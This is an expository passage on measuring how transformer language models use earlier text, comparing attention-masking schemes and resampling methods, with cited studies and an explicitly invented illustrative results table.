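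These experiments removed or altered components, whereas a source mask leaves every component working and takes away one sentence, so the 70% figure doesn't apply to source masks. Compensation is also limited because a head that responds to the loss can recover the code only if it's still available elsewhere. In a standard transformer under a full early mask, no state outside the source contains the code, so compensation may change a guess but can't recover the code. Under a read-time mask, heads can get the code only from a relayed copy or from other text. The gap between the two masks therefore already includes whatever compensation recovers from relayed copies.

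Counterweights affect how to interpret the margin. Suppose reading ER adds 6 nats to its margin and a later head normally subtracts 2. Masking the source removes both contributions, so the margin falls by 4. This drop understates what the model read from the source, but correctly measures how much the final preference depended on reading it. Overcorrection is a bigger problem because it could push the model towards a wrong answer, making it falsely appear to depend on the source. A score well below the never-shown baseline would be a warning sign of overcorrection.

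### Reading the scores together

The table below gives invented results for questions with four candidate codes. Accuracy is 92% in every row when nothing is hidden, and the never-shown text contains no copy of the code.

| Filler mask | Read-time source mask | Early source mask | Never shown | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 25% | 25% | The question's tokens needed to read the source's own keys and values |
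| 90% | 60% | 25% | 25% | Relayed copies supported part of the accuracy, and the rest required the source |
| 90% | 90% | 25% | 25% | The information came from the source, but relayed copies were enough |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 25% | The text contains another copy, or the early mask missed a route |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | The model could answer without the information |
| 90% | 10% | 25% | 25% | Relayed information misled the model, or the read-time mask disturbed it |
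| 90% | 60% | 5% | 25% | The early mask did extra harm, so its gap from the read-time mask overstates relay |
| 40% | 27% | 25% | 25% | No conclusion, because hiding irrelevant text already ruins most answers |

The leak test distinguishes the two explanations in the fourth row, because it reacts to a missed route but not to a second copy.

If the answer is unchanged under the read-time mask, the model can answer without the question's tokens reading the sentence's keys and values. The most common error is to conclude from this result alone that the model never stored the sentence. Three of the rows above have a read-time score of 90%, and they support three different conclusions. In all three, the sentence's keys and values are still in the cache, because a mask only hides them. In the third row, the answer is unchanged because the model had stored the information in more than one place.

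Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the two masks shows that the read-time score alone can greatly understate how much the earlier records matter. Hiding those records after processing lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on questions about them by only about 6 points, but rebuilding the later states without them lowered it by another 20.

The contrast is starker in the quantity task, where Qwen3-32B still gave 36 complete answers with the old record masked, but only 3 when the researchers deleted the record and recomputed everything. Deletion also moved the later text to new positions, so it is not purely an early mask, but the model probably lost most of the other answers because it no longer had access to relayed information. The 36 answers are therefore weak evidence that the model often had no need of the unit in the old record.

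### Direct and total influence

A sentence can also affect an answer by changing what the model writes next. This matters most for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of such steps by masking sentences and by resampling them. They used a 48-layer model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

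For the masking test, they kept the words of a solution fixed and stopped all later tokens from attending to sentence $i$, in every layer and head. They then compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the mask. For a later sentence $j$ with $n_j$ tokens, the score is

$$s(i \to j) = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{t \in j} \log D_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities at token $t$, which is zero if they are identical and grows the more they differ. Taking the logarithm before averaging keeps one token from dominating the result. If a sentence has two tokens with divergences of 0.1 and 0.001, the ordinary average is about 0.05, while averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.01.

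For the resampling test, the model wrote 100 continuations that kept sentence $i$ and 100 that began just before it, so it could replace the sentence. Bogdan and colleagues discarded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the final answers. They measured the influence of $i$ on a later sentence by how much more often a similar sentence appeared when $i$ was present. In one solution, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability of a later decision to go through each step again by 0.32. A sentence that summed up a count lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22.

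Resampling measures the total effect of a sentence, including everything the model later writes because of it. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts towards the wrong answer, 20, but its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rises sharply at sentence 13, where it begins converting the number to decimal. Masking sentence 13 cannot undo this change in approach, because the fixed text already contains the whole conversion. Masking is better at finding links between particular steps. For example, it connected sentence 32, which completes the decimal value, to two later sentences that check that value.

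Bogdan and colleagues describe the masking score as a direct effect, but it also includes influence relayed through hidden states. Their mask is an early mask, applied to every later token, so a change at sentence $j$ may arise because $j$ can no longer attend to $i$, or because the sentences in between could not take in information from $i$ and pass it on. The score does exclude influence through changes in the written words. Masking $i$ only from the tokens of $j$ would isolate the effect of $j$ attending to $i$ directly. McGrath and colleagues' direct effect is even narrower, because it holds every other component at its normal output.

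The two methods' scores had a positive rank correlation in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average was only 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40), as expected if more of the influence between nearby sentences is direct. Bogdan and colleagues consider these values substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 is too weak for one method to replace the other when studying a particular pair of sentences.

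The comparison was also meant to support two stated assumptions of the masking test, that token probabilities capture a sentence's meaning and that suppressing attention does not cause problematic behaviour by giving the model input unlike any in its training. Resampling relies on neither assumption, so agreement with it is some evidence for both. But the scores could agree this well on average even if the mask badly disturbed the model at some sentences. Bogdan and colleagues themselves list the unfamiliar input as a limitation.

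Resampling also has a redundancy problem, because the model may write the missing idea a few sentences later. In the follow-up paper *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) count how many resamples it takes to eliminate a sentence's content, which they call its resilience. They then measure the sentence's effect with that content completely absent. This is the same remedy as masking every copy of the secret code together.

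### Other models, tasks and distances

The broad finding that models need access to a stated value transfers fairly well. In *Lost with a Map*, hiding the value cut accuracy by more than half in all eight models, while the filler masks had almost no effect. Finer results transfer less reliably. On questions about current facts, Zhou and colleagues compared hiding whole outdated records with hiding only the outdated value inside them. The narrower mask gained 28 and 37 correct answers out of 1,800 in two Qwen models but lost 182 in Llama-3.2-3B. In the quantity task, however, the narrower mask preserved every answer in all eight models.

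Further training can change the result within a single model. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) applied the masking test from *Thought Anchors* to versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct saved after three successive stages of training, using addition problems that the models solved in writing. Dalton scored each step by its largest average effect on any later step or on the answer. Steps that applied a carry scored higher after the second and third stages than after the first, while formatting and repetitions of the problem scored low throughout. Yet probes detected carry information about equally well in the first and last versions. Each version wrote its own solutions, so differences in wording may explain part of the change. The second stage also increased sensitivity to masking without a comparable gain in accuracy.

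*Thought Anchors* includes resampling results for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but no masking results for it. The evidence that the two methods agree therefore comes from 20 solutions by one model.

The wording of irrelevant text can alter which attention connections matter. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies filler text placed after a question, which can improve a model's answer even though the filler adds no facts. Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers while masks stopped the filler from attending to one part of the prompt at a time. When the filler was a counting sequence, blocking its attention to itself did more harm than blocking its attention to the question. When the filler was random numbers, blocking its attention to the worked examples at the start of the prompt caused the largest loss, and blocking its attention to the question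 had no effect. Only the random-number prompts had worked examples, so the two sets of prompts differed in more than their filler.

Adding text between the source and the answer can also change how information reaches the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that without filler, DeepSeek V3's answer position gave at most 15.8% of its attention to the question, at layer 40. With filler in between, the question's share at that layer fell to 3% to 4%, while the filler received 13% to 18%. The filler positions in turn attended to the question. Attention weights alone don't prove that the answer used information relayed through the filler, though the paper also reports swaps of cached states that changed the answer. Masking the source from the answer position might therefore have a large effect in a short prompt and a small one in a longer prompt, even if the answer depends equally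 on the source in both.

Distance can have a different effect when the text contains competing values. *Lost with a Map* compared hiding the original mention of the old value with hiding that of the new value after a user changed a request. At the turn of the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference and the other four depended more on the old mention, a shift that testing at a single distance would have missed. Hiding the old mention still moved the margin by 4.73 to 11.59 nats. The masks covered only the original mentions, so the models may have depended less on the new mention because later tokens had copied the new value.
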